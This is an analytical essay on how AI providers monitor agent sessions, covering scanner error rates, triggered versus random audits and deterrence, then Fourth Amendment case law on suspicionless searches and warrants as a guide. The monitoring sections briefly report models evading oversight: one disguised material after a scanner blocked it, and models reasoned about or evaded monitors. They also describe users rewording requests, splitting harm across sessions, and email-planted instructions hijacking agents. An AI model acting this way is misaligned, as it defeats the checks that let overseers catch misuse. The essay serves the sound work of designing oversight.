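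The pair catches more harmful sessions when both checks miss the same ones. A person reads a session only if both checks flag it, so the pair catches 85.5% of harmful sessions if the checks' errors are independent, and 90% if the costly check would also miss everything the cheap one misses. However much the misses overlap, the costly check cannot recover a session that the cheap one let through.

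Combining different kinds of check reduces the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempts to defeat their safeguards and found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. But the comparison did not cover harmless sessions, where independence matters most.

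It is better to measure how often the second check wrongly confirms the harmless cases that reach it. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the false-flag rate fell from 8.5% after the filter to 0.4% after the reasoning stage, so the reasoning stage upheld roughly one in twenty of the filter's false flags. At that rate, the hypothetical provider would have about 2,500 false flags a day and a precision of about 3%, much worse than the 15% calculated by assuming that the two checks err independently.

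### Whom the scanners flag

False flags fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles harmful activity. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a test written for experts. The probes that Google DeepMind and Reflection AI built to detect cyberattacks show the same pattern.

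| Scanner | Ordinary harmless material | Harmless material that resembles the harm |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 1.5% of general chemistry questions | 26% of expert chemistry questions |
| Gemini probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts | 6.7% of harmless security questions; 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security |
| Reflection AI probe (Alfano and colleagues) | 0.56% of coding sessions | 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test set for cyber misuse |

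These mistakes partly reflect the limits of the classifiers. Distinguishing a dangerous chemistry question from an advanced one requires considerable knowledge of chemistry, and Anthropic found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. False flags also depend on which errors developers choose to tolerate. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for their probe, they weighted a false flag on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false flag on a harmless security question. They consider occasionally flagging such questions acceptable.

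That is a sensible way to keep the total number of mistakes down, since there is far more ordinary traffic than security traffic. It also means security professionals bear much more of the error than everyone else.

Suppose the law firm does nothing wrong and runs 20 sessions a day, or about 5,000 in a working year. At the invented error rates, the cheap check wrongly flags 25 of them a year, and the costly check wrongly confirms one every four years. If the breach lawsuit makes each check ten times as likely to err on the firm's files, the cheap check flags 250 sessions a year and the costly check confirms 25 of them. Because the two increases multiply, a person reads the firm's client's emails a hundred times as often.

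Longer tasks also produce more false flags, because the scanner can make a mistake at each step. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per action. If errors were independent, an agent that took 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses the system, include a block. Some of those blocks will have been correct. Rates per action, per query and per session are therefore not comparable, and a provider can make its scanner look better by reporting the rate for the smallest unit.

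### Looking at fewer sessions

Suppose the provider examines only sessions that meet some trigger, such as an attempt to connect to an unfamiliar server. In the example, 2% of all sessions meet the trigger, including 40% of the harmful ones. The same two checks then run on 200,000 sessions, 40 of them harmful. A random sample of 1% would contain 100,000 sessions, on average one of them harmful.

| Design | Sessions examined | True flags after both checks | False flags after both checks | Precision | Harmful sessions missed |
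|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan everything | 10,000,000 | 86 | 500 | 15% | 14 |
| Trigger | 200,000 | 34 | 10 | 77% | 66 |
| 1% random sample | 100,000 | about 1 | 5 | 15% | 99 |

The scanners are identical in all three designs, so precision is higher with the trigger only because harm is 20 times as common among the sessions that meet it. The trigger also spares 9.8 million sessions a day from examination. But no software examines 60 of the 66 harmful sessions that the triggered design misses, so better scanners would not find those 60.

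Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm. Missing 52 more cases a day to avoid 490 false flags would be reasonable for spam, but very hard to defend for attempts to build a biological weapon. The result also depends heavily on the invented 40%. If the trigger picked sessions no better than chance, those sessions would contain 2% of the harm, and precision would be 15%, the same as scanning everything.

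The random sample is clearly the worst of the three at catching individual sessions, but it is much better at catching people who keep offending. If someone runs 100 harmful sessions, each has a 1% chance of being sampled and, if sampled, a 95% chance of being flagged by the cheap check. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − 0.0095)^100, or about 62%. If the costly check must also confirm the flag, the chance is about 58%. Both figures assume that each session's outcome is independent of the others. An offender with a reliable way past the scanner will get past it all 100 times, even if the provider scans everything.

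Random samples are also the only way to learn what a trigger leaves out. If a trigger missed 60 harmful sessions a day, a 1% sample of the sessions it didn't flag would include about 18 of them in a month, enough to show that the trigger has a serious gap. A common fault in an agent would show up even faster. If a new version started deleting the wrong files in 1,000 sessions a day, about ten of them would be in the first day's sample.

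Problems confined to a small group of cases are harder to detect. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates an audit of an AI system that fails 15% of the time, three times the permitted rate, in a group that makes up 1% of its cases. The overall failure rate is only 2.1%, so the system passed a random audit of 1,600 cases practically every time. A guarantee would require 312 cases from the small group, and an auditor drawing at random would need 31,200 cases to get them. A provider that wants to know how its scanner treats a small group, such as security researchers or law firms, would do better to sample that group separately.

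### Deterrence by random audit

Tax authorities audit only some returns and rely on the threat of an audit to keep other taxpayers honest. In the simplest economic model, a penalty deters an offender when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from the offence. A low chance of detection can therefore deter people if the penalty is large enough.

In the example, scanning everything detects 85.5% of harmful sessions after both checks, so a penalty of 1.2 times the gain is enough to deter misuse. With a 1% sample, the chance of detection falls to 0.855% and the penalty must be 117 times the gain. A lawyer who could be disbarred might well face a penalty that large, but a criminal using a stolen login would not, because the most the provider can do directly is close an account that belongs to someone else.

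The advantage of random sampling over a trigger here is that nobody can arrange to stay out of a properly random sample. An offender who knows what the trigger is, and can do the harm without setting it off, has no chance of being caught by it. This is true even though the trigger in the example catches 34% of harmful sessions on average, and so seems a much stronger deterrent than the sample.

All of this assumes someone who knows about the audits, cares about the penalty and will still be there when it is imposed. Many users meet these conditions, but an agent may not. It has no money or licence to lose, and it often starts each task with no memory of the last one, so a penalty in one session may not influence the next. If text planted in an email has hijacked the agent, the person responsible is someone other than the account holder.

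In Claude Code, a block sets the agent back very little. Anthropic designed it this way so that the classifier's mistakes don't ruin long tasks. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The system stops the agent and calls in the user only after three refusals in a row, or 20 in total. This works well for a well-behaved agent, but an agent that is set on a forbidden result may try to get around the block. OpenAI describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised the material that the scanner had recognised.

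Some models reason about whether and how someone is checking them. OpenAI measures how often Astra reasons about grading, rewards or monitoring, and separately counts how often it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines a test. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers instructed it to, although it broke security rules less often overall than its predecessor. Surveillance might deter an agent that reasons this way, but if the agent behaves well only when it detects a check, the deterrent stops working when it believes nobody is looking. A random audit after the task avoids part of this problem, because the agent has no sign during the task that its session will be chosen.

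Training is the closest thing to a penalty that could change an agent's behaviour. If a developer trains the next version against the misconduct that audits find, that version may do less of it, but it may also get better at hiding it. Alfano and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' written reasoning became a less reliable sign of misconduct once training rewarded them for satisfying the monitor. Random audits of agents are therefore more useful for finding faults than for deterring them. Even one discovery can be valuable, because the same model may be running in millions of other sessions.

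### Harm spread over many sessions

All the figures so far depend on the assumption that a harmful session looks harmful when examined. This assumption fails for misuse built from innocent-looking steps, which a user can spread "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", according to OpenAI's threat model for Astra.

Suppose an operation is split into 50 sessions, each indistinguishable from ordinary work. The first check flags each session at its false-flag rate of 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of flagging at least one. A flagged session would look no more suspicious than the 50,000 others flagged with it. The second check would most likely dismiss it, as it dismisses 99% of harmless sessions. The chance that any of the 50 reaches a human reviewer is about 0.25%, and the reviewer would see nothing wrong with it.

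Harm that builds gradually is hard to detect even within one conversation. Kramár and colleagues report that the selected Gemini probe missed 8.6% of attacks that came in a single short prompt, but 26% of those that developed over several turns.

Small samples do no better. A 1% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50 sessions, but a single innocent-looking session isn't evidence of anything. The chance of including two or more, which a reviewer could begin to compare, is about 9%. Even then, the reviewer couldn't tell from the sample which of its 100,000 sessions belong together.

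The provider could sample accounts instead, following 1% of them for a month and reading each account's sessions together. This would show the whole operation if the sample included the right account, but the chance of that is only 1%, whereas sampling by session gave a 62% chance of catching someone whose 100 sessions were each recognisably harmful. With the same amount of reading, the provider has to choose which kind of offender it would rather catch. Scanning every account's history would cover both, which is the argument providers make for keeping data across sessions, but it requires storing far more about everyone. It would still miss an operation divided among several accounts unless the provider could link them to the same person.

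## When have courts allowed searches of people nobody suspects?

Scanning every account's history means searching many people nobody suspects. The US Supreme Court has let governments search railway workers, schoolchildren and drivers without suspicion, usually when the search guarded against a specific danger, followed fixed rules and had a main purpose other than catching criminals. It has also struck down several such programmes, including one that found offenders at a much higher rate than those it upheld.

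### Where the special-needs test came from

The test for these searches comes from a case in which the student searched was under suspicion. In 1980 a teacher at a New Jersey high school found two girls smoking in a lavatory, against the school's rules. One of them, a 14-year-old called T. L. O. in court records, denied that she smoked at all. An assistant vice principal opened her purse and found cigarettes and rolling papers, which he associated with marijuana. He then searched the whole purse and found marijuana, a list of students who owed her money, and two letters that linked her to drug dealing. He gave the evidence to the police.

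In *New Jersey v. T. L. O.* (1985), Justice White held for the majority that the search of a student's purse was lawful. School officials must obey the Fourth Amendment, but they don't need a warrant or probable cause, because waiting for either would make everyday discipline too slow. They may search a student if they have reasonable grounds to expect evidence that the student broke the law or a school rule, and if the search goes no further than those grounds justify. White treated the search of the purse as two searches. The report of smoking justified looking for cigarettes, and the rolling papers found in that search justified looking for drugs.

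Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but thought White had made it too easy for judges to weigh the interests themselves. In his view, the framers of the Fourth Amendment had already weighed them when they required a warrant and probable cause, and judges could do so again only when "special needs, beyond the normal need for law enforcement" make those requirements impracticable. The Court adopted his phrase two years later in a case about the search of a probationer's home.

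The resulting test has two parts. A court first asks whether the search serves some purpose other than ordinary crime control. If it does, the court weighs the government's need against the intrusion on privacy and considers whether requiring suspicion of each person would be practical. If the search has no such purpose, the court applies the usual rules without this weighing.

### Railway crews and customs officers

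In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives Association* (1989), the Court used the test to uphold searches of people officials had no evidence against. Federal rules required railways to test employees' blood and urine after train accidents, and allowed them to test employees who broke certain safety rules. The Court treated the private railways as acting for the government. Education Week (1989) reported that a worker who refused faced suspension for up to nine months, and that one who tested positive could lose the job.

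The government had good evidence that railway employees impaired by alcohol or drugs had caused 45 accidents and incidents over eight years, killing 34 people, injuring 66 and doing more than $28 million of damage. Suspicion would also have been a poor guide to who was impaired, because impaired workers seldom show signs that a colleague, or even a doctor, would notice. Justice Marshall dissented, calling the majority "shortsighted" for letting basic rights give way to "momentary emergencies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Uphold Drug Tests for Rail, Customs Workers*.

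The accident tests had features of both suspicionless and triggered monitoring. Crew members gave samples only after an accident, but the accident gave no reason to suspect any one of them. A provider would do something similar if an agent wiped a customer's files and the provider then read the records of every agent that had been working on the same system. The event would justify the search, and a rule written beforehand would determine whose records the provider could read.

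The Court decided *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989) on the same day, and in that case the government had much weaker evidence. The US Customs Service required a urine test from employees seeking posts that involved stopping drug smugglers, carrying a gun or handling classified material. Employees knew about the test in advance and could give the sample in a private stall while a monitor listened nearby. A laboratory tested only for five kinds of drug and ran a second, different test on any sample that failed the first. A doctor looked for an innocent explanation before telling the agency about a positive result. An employee who had no explanation could lose the job, but the Service could not give the result to prosecutors without the employee's written consent.

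The Customs Service's drug testing was much like a provider's layered scan, with a broad check, a stricter one and then a human reviewer. The union's lawyer told the Court that no more than five of 3,600 employees had tested positive. The head of the Customs Service had said at the outset that he believed the agency was "largely drug-free".

Five of the nine justices nevertheless upheld the tests for employees who stopped smugglers or carried guns. Justice Kennedy reasoned that smugglers could bribe or blackmail an officer who used drugs, and that an impaired officer with a gun might kill someone. He didn't think the handful of positives counted against the programme, because it was partly meant to deter drug users from seeking these posts. When the aim is deterrence, he wrote, a low rate of positives is more logically a "hallmark of success". He compared the programme to airport screening,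 which had checked more than 9.5 billion people in 15 years and found 42,000 firearms, or about one for every 226,000 people.

But a low rate could also mean there was never much to find. Airport screening began after a wave of hijackings, whereas the Customs Service had no earlier figure showing a drug problem, and its own head had doubted there was one. A provider that scans everyone for weapons misuse and finds almost none would face the same difficulty. To show that scanning deterred people, it would need another measure, such as how often they attempted misuse before they knew about the scan.

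Justice Scalia had voted to uphold the railway tests, but he dissented here because he saw neither frequent drug use among customs employees nor a proven link between drug use and harm. The government had not named a case in which drugs had led an officer to take a bribe or shoot badly. He called the rules an "immolation of privacy and human dignity" and thought their real purpose was to set an example, as the head of the Service had more or less admitted in a memorandum to staff. He suggested that a general fear might be enough to justify testing where an accident would be so catastrophic that no risk is tolerable, as in the secured areas of a nuclear power plant.

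Even the majority sent one part of the programme back to the lower court. That part covered jobs that supposedly involved classified material, including baggage clerk, animal caretaker and messenger, and the justices doubted that people in those jobs would see anything sensitive.

### Schools, candidates and a hospital

Six years later Scalia wrote the majority opinion in *Vernonia School District 47J v. Acton* (1995), which upheld random drug tests for school athletes in a small Oregon town. This time there was evidence of a drug problem. Disciplinary referrals had more than doubled since the early 1980s, and the trial court had found that athletes led the drug culture. The school tested every athlete at the start of the season and then 10% of them each week, with a student drawing the names blindly while two adults watched. Only a few officials saw the results, and they kept them for no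 more than a year and did not pass them to the police. After a confirmed positive, the student could choose between a six-week assistance programme and suspension from sport.

The family that sued argued that the school should test only students it suspected of using drugs. Scalia thought that could well be worse, because teachers might pick on troublesome students who didn't use drugs, being tested would become a "badge of shame", and teachers aren't trained to spot drug use. Justice O'Connor answered in dissent that blanket searches can reach thousands or millions of people, whereas anyone can avoid a search based on suspicion by not acting suspiciously. Her answer works only if suspicion follows conduct fairly closely, but AI scanners often flag chemists and security researchers for doing their jobs.

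Scalia also pointed out that the Court has repeatedly refused to require the least intrusive effective search. This makes some sense for judges, since a lawyer can always think of a less intrusive alternative after the fact. A provider designing its own scanner has less excuse for ignoring narrower options, because it can try one first and measure what it misses.

In *Board of Education v. Earls* (2002) the Court went further and upheld drug tests for students in any competitive extracurricular activity, including the choir, in an Oklahoma district with much weaker evidence of a drug problem. Justice O'Connor, dissenting again, still thought *Vernonia* was wrongly decided, and added that the Oklahoma programme failed even by its standard.

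The Court has also rejected some suspicionless searches. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), it struck down a Georgia law requiring candidates for certain state offices to pass a drug test, because the state had shown no concrete danger. Georgia had no evidence of drug use among its officials, and candidates could choose the test date, so a drug user only had to abstain beforehand. The law was mostly a way for the state to display its opposition to drugs, the same motive Scalia had suspected in the Customs Service. The Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs* reports that courts have usually found that general concerns about the integrity or efficiency of a public workforce are not enough to justify testing.

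In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital in South Carolina tested certain pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police, under a policy it had worked out with police and prosecutors. The city said the threat of arrest was a way to get women into treatment. The Court accepted that treatment might be the ultimate goal, but it ruled against the city because the immediate purpose of the tests was to produce evidence for the police.

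### Checkpoints and their hit rates

The checkpoint cases begin with *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), in which the Court disallowed a stop that an officer had made just to check a driver's licence and registration. The justices objected mainly to the officer's unlimited choice of whom to stop, and suggested that police could question all oncoming traffic at a roadblock instead. An officer with that choice can act on a prejudice or a grudge, so it is misleading to call such stops "random", as people often do. In a blind draw like the one in Vernonia, nobody chooses who is searched.

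The Court had already approved permanent immigration checkpoints on highways near the Mexican border, in *United States v. Martinez-Fuerte* (1976). Traffic there was too heavy for agents to study each car for signs of smuggling, and the stops were brief. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Court approved a checkpoint to catch drunk drivers, which delayed each vehicle by 25 seconds on average.

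Indianapolis then tried the same approach to find drugs. Between August and November 1998, police there ran six checkpoints, with lighted signs warning drivers in advance. Officers stopped a predetermined number of cars in sequence, looked in from outside, asked for a licence and walked a drug-sniffing dog around the vehicle. Stops averaged two or three minutes, and officers could search a car only with consent or particular suspicion. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down the programme by six votes to three.

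The table lists these programmes alongside the drug tests and airport screening. Chief Justice Rehnquist quoted the rates for *Martinez-Fuerte* and *Sitz* in his dissent in *Edmond*.

| Programme | People or vehicles checked | What officials found | Hit rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening, over 15 years | More than 9.5 billion people | 42,000 firearms | About 0.0004% | Upheld by lower courts |
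| Immigration checkpoint (*Martinez-Fuerte*) | Vehicles in one of the joined cases | Vehicles carrying illegal immigrants | 0.12% | Upheld |
| Customs drug tests (*Von Raab*) | 3,600 employees | At most 5 positives | At most 0.14% | Mostly upheld |
| Sobriety checkpoint (*Sitz*) | 126 vehicles | 2 drunk drivers | 1.6% | Upheld |
| Drug checkpoints (*Edmond*) | 1,161 vehicles | 104 arrests, 55 of them for drugs | 9.0%, or 4.7% for drugs alone | Struck down |

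These rates don't all measure the same thing, and the *Sitz* rate rests on only two arrests. But the unlawful checkpoint was clearly the most productive, even counting only drug arrests. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority this time, held that the checkpoint's main purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime, and that the Court had never approved a checkpoint for that.

Indianapolis argued that the drug trade does enormous damage. O'Connor agreed but held that the gravity of a threat cannot by itself determine what methods the police may use against it. The city also pointed out that its officers checked licences and looked for drunk drivers. O'Connor answered that if this were enough to justify the stops, police could set up a roadblock for any purpose as long as they added a licence check.

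Rehnquist makes a good point against O'Connor in his dissent. A driver loses the same two or three minutes whatever the city hopes to find, and the 49 arrests for other offences suggest that the stops did some good beyond catching drug offenders. If all that mattered were how much one stop intrudes on one driver, I think he would be right. O'Connor was more worried about how many stops there would be. Police can always name another crime worth looking for, and without a limit on purpose such stops could become a routine part of life. A high hit rate doesn't resolve that worry, since police would also find plenty of crime if they searched every house in a city.

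The Court was more lenient when police wanted drivers' help. In *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), Justice Breyer wrote for the Court that officers could stop motorists to ask what they knew about a recent hit-and-run, because the officers were approaching them as possible witnesses to the crime. The closest equivalent for a provider would be asking all its customers to check their own logs for contact with a malicious server. A provider that searched everyone's logs itself would go well beyond asking for help.

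A provider's hit rate depends on what counts as a search. If only human review counts, the hypothetical provider that scanned 10 million sessions a day had a hit rate of 15%, higher than that of the Indianapolis checkpoints. If the software's scan also counts, the provider found one harmful session for about every 116,000 it searched. That rate is far lower than the Customs Service's and only about twice that of airport screening.

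### Five tests

Taken together, the rulings suggest five tests for a search without suspicion:

- There is a concrete danger, and waiting for suspicion would not deal with it.
- The main purpose is something other than prosecution.
- The people who carry out the search have little say over whom they search.
- The search is brief, and people know about it.
- The results go only where the purpose requires.

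A programme that fails the purpose test is likely to be struck down however well it does on the other tests, as Indianapolis's was. The other tests are matters of degree, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another.

A search programme can have a purpose other than prosecution and still lead to prosecutions. The police in Michigan arrested the drunk drivers they caught, because an arrest took a dangerous driver off the road. The drug-testing programmes that the Court upheld in *Von Raab* and *Vernonia* had stricter limits and kept results from the police. An agent record full of a client's letters is more like a urine sample than the outside of a car, since both can reveal private facts unrelated to the search, so the stricter limits are the better model for a provider.

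### A scan for weapons

A scan for requests that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon does well on most of these tests. Providers have no record comparable to the railways' 34 deaths, but one successful attack could kill a great many people. Scalia, who demanded the most evidence in *Von Raab*, made an exception for nuclear plants that fits this kind of danger. Waiting for suspicion would also be impractical, because a provider knows little about most users beyond what they type.

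The purpose is easy to separate from prosecution, because the software can remove that danger by refusing the request or stopping the agent, even if the police never learn of it.

Discretion is harder to judge. The same software checks everyone, so no employee singles out the law firm. But someone has to define "weapon" and set the scanner's sensitivity, and those choices can still lead to some users being singled out. The Customs Service's list of sensitive posts came to include baggage clerks, and a scan for weapons could similarly spread to questions about hunting rifles or military history. A provider can limit this by naming the weapons it is looking for and reporting nothing else, just as the Customs laboratory tested for five kinds of drug and could not use the samples to look for anything more.

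The weapons scan is weakest on brevity. A driver in Michigan was delayed for 25 seconds, whereas the scanner checks the law firm's agent at every step, all day, and the text is kept afterwards under Anthropic's 30-day rule. The firm knows about the scan if the provider publishes its rules, but the people who wrote to the firm's client probably don't.

Telling people about a search also helps them evade it. A lower-court judge in the Customs case thought the tests were pointless because an employee with five days' notice could stop taking drugs. Kennedy replied that this was risky because the time a drug stays detectable varies from person to person and can be as long as 22 days. A scanner is easier to evade because a user can reword a request until one version works. It therefore makes sense for a provider to announce what it scans for but keep the exact threshold secret.

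The Customs rule on the use of results is too strict for this harm. A provider that finds someone about to release a pathogen should do more than close the account. O'Connor's opinion in *Edmond* leaves room for emergencies, since she thought a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. She also let officers at a lawful checkpoint act on unrelated offences that they properly come across. I would be much more cautious about letting a provider do the same, because a reviewer going through a law firm's files could come across evidence of almost anything, while an officer looking through a car window sees very little.

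### A scan for fraud

Fraud is an ordinary crime, so a provider that scans everyone to catch fraudsters is doing much the same as Indianapolis did with its checkpoints. The provider could describe its purpose as, for instance, protecting customers whose logins have been stolen, and that may well be true. But Indianapolis also said its checkpoints made the roads safer, and almost any crime can be described as a threat to somebody's safety.

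A provider's actions after a flag are better evidence of its purpose than its statements about the scan. If it blocks the fraudulent message, locks the stolen account and warns the owner, the scan would be worth running even if the police never heard about it. If its staff compile the flagged records into files for detectives, the provider looks more like the hospital in *Ferguson*. The Court ruled against that hospital's policy even though its ultimate aim may have been kind.

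Requiring suspicion before a search is also more practical for fraud than for weapons. Fraud victims complain to the provider or to their banks, and a thief using a stolen login often behaves differently from its owner. These signs sometimes appear only after the money is gone, so there is still a case for software that blocks obviously fraudulent actions by any agent. The case for letting staff read records without a complaint or some other sign of fraud is much weaker.

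### A scan for breaches of terms

A provider's terms forbid things as serious as building weapons and as minor as sharing a password. A scan for every breach would fail because most breaches do little harm, even though it would easily pass the purpose test, since the police have no interest in most of what it would find. A provider that searches everyone's records to show that it takes its rules seriously is in roughly the same position as Georgia was when it required candidates for office to take drug tests.

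Discretion is a problem here too, because a clause against "abusive" use could cover almost anyone.

Some of a provider's terms are more like the rules on driving licences, and the roadblock suggested in *Prouse* works quite well for those. The provider can check every customer's identity and payment details when the account opens, without needing to read anything the agent does afterwards.

For most other breaches, *T. L. O.* is the best guide. Smoking in the lavatory broke only a school rule, but the Court still let an official search the student's purse because a teacher had reported seeing her smoke. If someone reports that forty people at the law firm share one login, the provider has good reason to check the login history but not the client's emails, because a search has to stay related to what prompted it. The penalty should also relate to the breach. In *Vernonia*, a student who tested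 positive risked losing a place on the team but not at the school.

### How far a special need can stretch

The most common complaint about the special-needs test is that officials can stretch it to cover nearly anything. Justice Brennan objected in *T. L. O.* that the only definite thing about the majority's new standard was that it wasn't probable cause. Justice Scalia warned in *Von Raab* that if the government may test customs officers because they carry guns, it may also test construction workers and school crossing guards. The school drug-testing cases suggest that the critics had a point, although Scalia himself wrote the majority opinion in *Vernonia*. In that case the Court upheld testing of athletes, who were at the centre of a drug problem, and in *Earls* it upheld testing of students in other extracurricular activities, including choir. Justice Ginsburg joined the *Vernonia* majority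 but treated the question of testing all students as still open, and she wrote the dissent in *Earls*.

Weisburd (2020) reports in *Sentenced to Surveillance* that courts reviewing the electronic monitoring of people on probation or parole increasingly skip the special-needs test and apply a looser one, asking only whether the monitoring is "reasonable". Weisburd calls this shift "insidious" and warns that it could spread beyond electronic monitoring.

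The reply is that governments do lose under the special-needs test, as Georgia, Charleston and Indianapolis did. The Congressional Research Service finds that in public employment, courts have mostly confined the test to fairly narrow circumstances involving public safety, law enforcement or national security. Weisburd's evidence supports this reply to some extent, because governments would have less reason to argue for a looser standard if the test allowed every search.

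I think both sides are partly right, because they address different parts of the test. The Court now requires governments to show less danger than it once did, as the move from *Vernonia* to *Earls* illustrates. It has been stricter about searches meant mainly to gather evidence for the police.

The test is easy to stretch, which is a bigger problem for a provider than for a government. Officials in Indianapolis presumably thought their checkpoints were justified, but they lost because a court made the decision. When a provider applies the test to its own scanner, no judge reviews the result. The provider can still write down the danger and the purpose before the scan begins, narrowly enough that an outsider can tell when the scan has gone beyond them.

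### Where the analogy fails

These tests apply to AI monitoring only by analogy. None of the rulings was about AI, and they bind a provider only if it acts for the government. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, an unsigned 2014 note in the Harvard Law Review, observed that the Supreme Court had not yet dealt directly with data mining, the automated search of databases for useful patterns. *Chatrie* has since dealt with a search through many people's location data, but that search was ordinary crime control under a warrant.

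The biggest difference is that automated monitoring takes far fewer resources than police checkpoints. Indianapolis stationed about 30 officers at each checkpoint, so it could not have run one on every street. The Harvard note points out that the Court has relied on limited police resources to keep checkpoints from multiplying. Anthropic's scanner for weapons requests covers everyone and adds only about 1% to the computing power the model needs. A city that wanted to look for ten more kinds of crime would need many more officers, but a provider might only need to add ten items to a list. The limit on purpose therefore has to prevent the expansion that police budgets used to prevent.

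In other ways a provider deserves more latitude than a government. It can close an account but cannot put anyone in prison. Customers also have some choice. Judges allowed airport searches partly because passengers know about them and can decide not to fly. The law firm can decide not to use the agent, though its client may get no say.

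## What must a trigger show before it justifies a closer look?

A good trigger consists of specific facts that point to a particular record and that someone else can check. Those facts also limit how much a reviewer may read, because a reason to read one command in an agent's log is rarely a reason to read the whole log. American judges developed similar rules for the police, starting from the history of a kind of warrant that had almost no limits.

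### General warrants

In 1763 the British government wanted to punish whoever had produced issue 45 of *The North Briton*, which had attacked a speech by the king. Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, signed a warrant to arrest the authors, printers and publishers and seize their papers, without naming any of them. His messengers arrested 49 people, including John Wilkes, a member of Parliament, who sued and won. Halifax had also signed a warrant that named the writer John Entick but let the messengers take all his books and papers. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), Lord Camden ruled that this warrant was unlawful too.

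Customs officers in the American colonies had writs of assistance, which let them search any house for smuggled goods without giving a reason for choosing it. Security Boulevard (2026) traces the Fourth Amendment's requirement that warrants specifically describe what is to be searched or seized to a reaction against officers who could rummage through private papers hoping to find something incriminating.

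General warrants and sobriety checkpoints both affect people nobody suspects, but checkpoint officers stop cars by a fixed rule and see very little of what is inside. Under Halifax's general warrants, messengers chose whose house to enter and could take any papers they found. A provider that lets its staff open any record "to investigate misuse" is closer to a general warrant, since the employee decides both whose record to open and what counts as misuse.

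### Four cases about suspicion

The modern standard for a brief stop comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. Suspecting that they were planning a robbery, he stopped them, patted them down and found guns. The Supreme Court upheld the search because McFadden had "specific and articulable facts" and not just a hunch. Repetition made the walks past the window suspicious, though each was innocent on its own. The Court also cared that he kept the search narrow, feeling the outside of the men's clothes for weapons and reaching inside only when he found one.

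Facts in an agent record can add up in the same way. An attempt by the law firm's agent to reach an unfamiliar server is weak evidence on its own. It becomes much stronger if the agent has just opened an email containing instructions addressed to AI systems and the command would send files out rather than bring software in.

Information from other people raises a different problem, because it may not show that they know of any wrongdoing. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told Miami police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched a 15-year-old boy who fitted the description and found a gun. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful. Anyone who had seen the boy could have described him correctly, so the description didn't show that the caller knew about a gun. Justice Ginsburg also refused to make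 an exception for guns, because then anyone could have an enemy searched by making a phone call. She left open whether a report of a bomb would need the same support.

If a provider looks more closely at a customer whenever it receives an anonymous complaint, the customer's enemies can trigger that scrutiny. A law firm's opponent in a lawsuit could report that the firm was using its agent to steal passwords, and could give the firm's correct name and email address. Those details would show only that the complainant knew who the firm was. A complaint deserves more weight if it includes something the provider can confirm without reading any content, such as the time of an attack that matches a connection in the network log.

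Suspicion of one person also doesn't justify searching everyone nearby. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin. They also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Court held that "mere propinquity" to a suspect is not enough to justify a search. By the same reasoning, if one lawyer at the firm misuses an agent, the provider has no reason yet to read the other lawyers' records.

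Links between accounts can still be evidence. Two accounts that belong to the same firm are like two customers in the tavern, but accounts that use the same stolen payment card on the same computer probably belong to one person. If a provider ignored that link, someone could very easily divide an operation among accounts.

*Berger v. New York* (1967) dealt with how to limit a prolonged search. A New York law allowed judges to authorise hidden microphones for two months at a time. The police had to name the person they wanted to overhear, but they didn't have to specify the crime or the conversations they were looking for, and they could keep listening after they had heard what they needed. The Court struck the law down because it in effect gave officers a "roving commission".

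A trigger should justify monitoring only a specific subject for a limited time. A provider would repeat New York's mistake if it responded to one suspicious command by putting the whole firm under "enhanced monitoring" with no end date. For the connection attempt, the subject could be data leaving the firm, and the limit could be the task in question plus a week of checks on the same server. The provider would need a new fact to continue monitoring after that.

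### Searches that start from data

In all four cases the police began with a person or a place. With large databases they can begin with a pattern and find out afterwards who fits it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* classes two such methods as reverse warrants. With a geofence warrant, police ask a company which phones were in an area at a certain time, and with a keyword warrant, they ask who searched for certain words. An AI provider's scanner also starts from a pattern, so these warrants are the closest thing in criminal procedure to agent monitoring.

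Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In *Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they used one of these warrants to get Okello Chatrie's location data from Google. The Court reasoned that people can reasonably expect records of where their phones have been to stay private. Five justices joined that opinion. Justice Gorsuch agreed that it was a search, but reasoned that the data was Chatrie's property. Three justices dissented.

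The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, or whether prosecutors could use the evidence anyway because officers had relied on it in good faith. The UNC School of Government expects the good-faith exception to apply, in which case Chatrie would gain nothing from winning. It adds that nobody yet knows whether a valid geofence warrant is possible.

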